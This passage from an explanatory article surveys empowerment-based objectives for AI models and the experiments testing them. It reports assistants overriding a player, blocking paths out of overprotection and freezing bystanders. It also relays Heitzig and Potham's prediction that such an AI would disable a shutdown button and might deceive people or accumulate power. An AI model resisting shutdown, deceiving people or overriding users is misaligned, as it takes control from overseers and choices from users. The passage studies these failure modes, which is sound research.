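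Some choices are meant to be final. Commenters mentioned a protester tied to a tree and a person who decides to die after centuries of good life. Cannell accepts that the AI would try to prevent suicide and counts this in its favour, since most suicidal people would prefer to be rid of their suffering if they could. Another commenter replied that several countries allow euthanasia and that it is sometimes the moral choice. If the AI is wrong about a case like this, people need some way to overrule it. Cannell thinks such a safeguard is useful only if the AI's objective is wrong to begin with, and whether it is wrong is the point in dispute.

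Someone also has to decide whose empowerment counts. Cannell leaves open whether the AI should include animals, aliens or people who have died, and suggests that a broad definition would last longer. A narrow one could be dangerous, because an AI that served only a fixed group of people might try to end reproduction. Empowerment can be hard to apply even to a single animal; Byrnes, for example, has no idea how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle.

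Byrnes would prefer an AI that aims at human flourishing and increases people's power when that helps. This approach brings back the problem of specifying human values, which Cannell hoped to avoid.

### Assistants in experiments

Researchers have built simple assistants that help someone without knowing their goal. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques trained an assistant to increase the choices available to a "leader". They estimated choice in several ways. One was to count the states the leader could reach within a given number of steps, which amounts to measuring empowerment when nothing is random. They tested the assistant in three environments and measured success by the leader's reward, which the assistant never saw.

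In a grid world, the assistant opened a door for the leader. With a long enough horizon, it also moved out of the way so the leader could go down a tunnel to a large reward. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the tunnel, because the leader would have had fewer choices inside.

Suppose a dead-end corridor of six cells leads off one corner of the hall, and the leader can walk in and out. Within two steps, the leader can reach 11 cells from a central cell of the hall but only five from the middle of the corridor. An assistant that looks two steps ahead therefore has a reason to keep the leader out. At a long horizon, the leader can reach all 22 cells from anywhere, and blocking the corridor would cut that to 16. This is good evidence that a longer horizon can correct one kind of overprotection, provided the leader can come back. If the corridor had a one-way door, the assistant would have a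 reason to block it at long horizons too.

In a game of tag, the assistants had to protect a leader from pursuers. Cannell reports that they did better than assistants trained directly on the leader's reward, probably because the number of choices gave them more frequent feedback.

*AvE* (2020), by Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, tested an AI copilot that shared control of a spacecraft with human players in the landing game Lunar Lander. The copilot learned to choose actions based on the craft's state and the player's input, and its reward included a term for the player's empowerment. Heitzig and Potham explain that the method approximated empowerment by how widely the craft's final states varied under random actions. Du and colleagues expected this reward term to help because a stable craft is easier to steer.

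With a suitable weight on empowerment, the copilot made the craft more stable and helped players land. When the weight was too high, it overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground. Cannell attributes the hovering to a badly chosen setting and a short game. A real craft would run out of fuel, so a far-sighted copilot would land it. But it would land to avoid a crash or because of what people could do afterward, while the player may simply want to land.

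Myers and colleagues wanted a method that worked in larger environments, so they used successor representations, which describe a state by what is likely to follow it. They estimated the person's influence by how much knowing the person's action helps a network identify the real later state, and based the assistant's reward on that estimate. EELMA, the method for measuring language-model agents, estimates influence in the same way. Their method outperformed earlier ones on simple benchmarks and also worked in Overcooked, a game in which players cook together.

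*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write text or code. Its method, Empower, needs only existing human writing. At a given point in a document, it uses a language model to estimate the probability of the text that follows, then selects the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next five words had probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The combined probability is 0.62 after four words and 0.18 after five. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant would learn to write four words and then stop.

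The four predictable words carry only 0.70 bits of information about what the writer wanted. Under certain assumptions, such a figure is an approximate upper bound on the empowerment of the completion. The person gives up little influence by letting the assistant write routine code, and reaches the next real decision sooner. This approach can fail when a predictable choice is important. If programmers leave a safety check on 99 times out of 100, the choice carries little information on average, so the assistant may fill in "on" for the one who needs it off, even if the consequences are serious.

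### When helping one person disempowers another

These assistants each served one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander whom the assistant had no reason to help. They measured how much effective empowerment the bystander lost compared with a situation in which the assistant acted at random. Both totals add up the bystander's influence along the path that events take:

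$$D_B = \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t E_B(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t E_B(s_t)\Big]$$

A positive value means that the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

The researchers generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each headed for a goal, which moved whenever they reached it. One type of assistant maximised the user's three-step empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The table shows how often each type disempowered the bystander, with 100 layouts per row.

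| What the assistant could do | Maximising empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user had no reason to go there. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when it moved near the user.

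The definition above counts any loss, however small. If an assistant were as likely to help the bystander as to harm it, about half the layouts would count as disempowerment, so most of these rates are weak evidence of the average effect. The 96 per cent rate and the gap between the two objectives in the last two rows are much stronger evidence.

That gap doesn't mean that maximising empowerment makes an assistant considerate. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment-maximising assistant had little reason to freeze the bystander because its calculation already assumed the bystander would move at random. An assistant that inferred the goal may have treated the bystander's movements as interference. A more accurate model of the bystander could change the result.

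The researchers also tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 layouts they used. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user's reward fell significantly. An equal sum is only one possible weighting, and the assistant would need to know what every bystander can do.

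### An objective for whole populations

Heitzig and Potham propose a way to combine the power of many people over time. They start from individual power, $W_h(s)$, which is based on how reliably person *h* could achieve a range of possible goals. The AI doesn't try to work out which goal anyone actually has. Its long-term objective is

$$L(s) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t \Big(\sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h(s_t)}\Big)^{\eta}\Big)^{\rho}\right]$$

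With ξ, η and ρ all set to 1, each person adds a penalty of $2^{-W}$ at every step, where W is their power in bits, and the AI minimizes the expected discounted total. Someone with no bits of power adds 1, someone with one bit adds 0.5, and someone with ten bits adds about 0.001. Extra power for people who already have a lot therefore barely reduces this total. Raising ξ gives more protection to the least powerful, raising η evens out power over time, and raising ρ makes the AI more averse to uncertainty.

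Heitzig and Potham especially want to protect a person's last real choice. Suppose two people have one bit each, and each adds a penalty of 1/2, for a total of 1. If the AI takes away one person's bit, that person's penalty rises to 1, which equals the original total for both, so no gain for the other person can make up for the loss.

With ξ = 1, this protection fails once two other people benefit. Three people with one bit each have a total penalty of 1.5. If the AI removes one person's only choice and gives each of the others five reliable options, the total falls to 1.4. Heitzig and Potham prove that the protection holds against gains to *k* others, who also start with one bit each, if $k \le 2^{\xi}-1$. To protect one person against gains to eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33, and the objective would then depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power.

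The AI also maximises "softly". It usually takes the highest-scoring action but sometimes takes others, because the measure will almost certainly leave out something important about power. With the setting from Heitzig and Potham's experiment, the AI is 32 times as likely to take a given action as one that scores one bit lower.

In that small experiment, a robot shared a grid world with one simulated person, who wanted to reach a cell behind a locked door. The robot counted every open cell as a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help without the AI knowing the person's goal. With only one person, the experiment couldn't test the rules for sharing power between people.

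### What the objective would make an AI do

The other predictions come from analysing simple situations mathematically. In one, a person wants the AI to do either A or B but gives the wrong input 10 per cent of the time. The AI can require the same input several times in a row before acting, and starts again if the inputs differ. The table shows the person's chance of getting what they want, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step.

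| Matching inputs required | Discounted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.958 |

Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to ask for confirmation only once, because the delay from asking again would outweigh the few extra mistakes it prevented. An AI that maximised the person's channel capacity would have no reason to ask, because channel capacity does not account for human error. Heitzig and Potham also expect their AI to make binding promises about how it will respond to commands, since people can plan better when they know what a command will do.

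The AI's response to being switched off is less reassuring. Heitzig and Potham find that it would usually let people pause it with a button, unless it thought they relied too much on its help or would press the button too often. In most cases, it would disable a button that destroyed it, because pressing that button would permanently deprive people of its help.

The AI would tolerate little risk of being destroyed. For example, suppose a person has five bits of power with the AI's help and three without it, and a working button that destroys the AI adds one bit while the AI exists. With γ = 0.99 and the other settings at 1, the AI would leave the button working only if it expected the person to press it less than about once in 600 steps.

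The objective could also encourage the AI to deceive people, because in some situations they are more likely to achieve their goals if they have false beliefs about what others will do. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between people's beliefs and the AI's model of human behaviour. The AI might also gain more power than it gives, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. Designers could make people less dependent on the AI by having it assume a small chance that it will later start acting at random or against people.

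Heitzig and Potham leave open how to compute the objective in large environments, how to account for people's power over one another, and who counts as human. They call for independent attempts to break the approach and for tests with real people. One danger they name is wishful thinking, in which a convenient but wrong model of human behaviour or list of goals leads the AI to predict that people have plenty of power when they don't. They also suggest a compromise in which the AI gradually learns which goals people are likely to have and gives those more weight. That would make the AI more useful to people with particular aims but bring back the risk of misjudging what they want.
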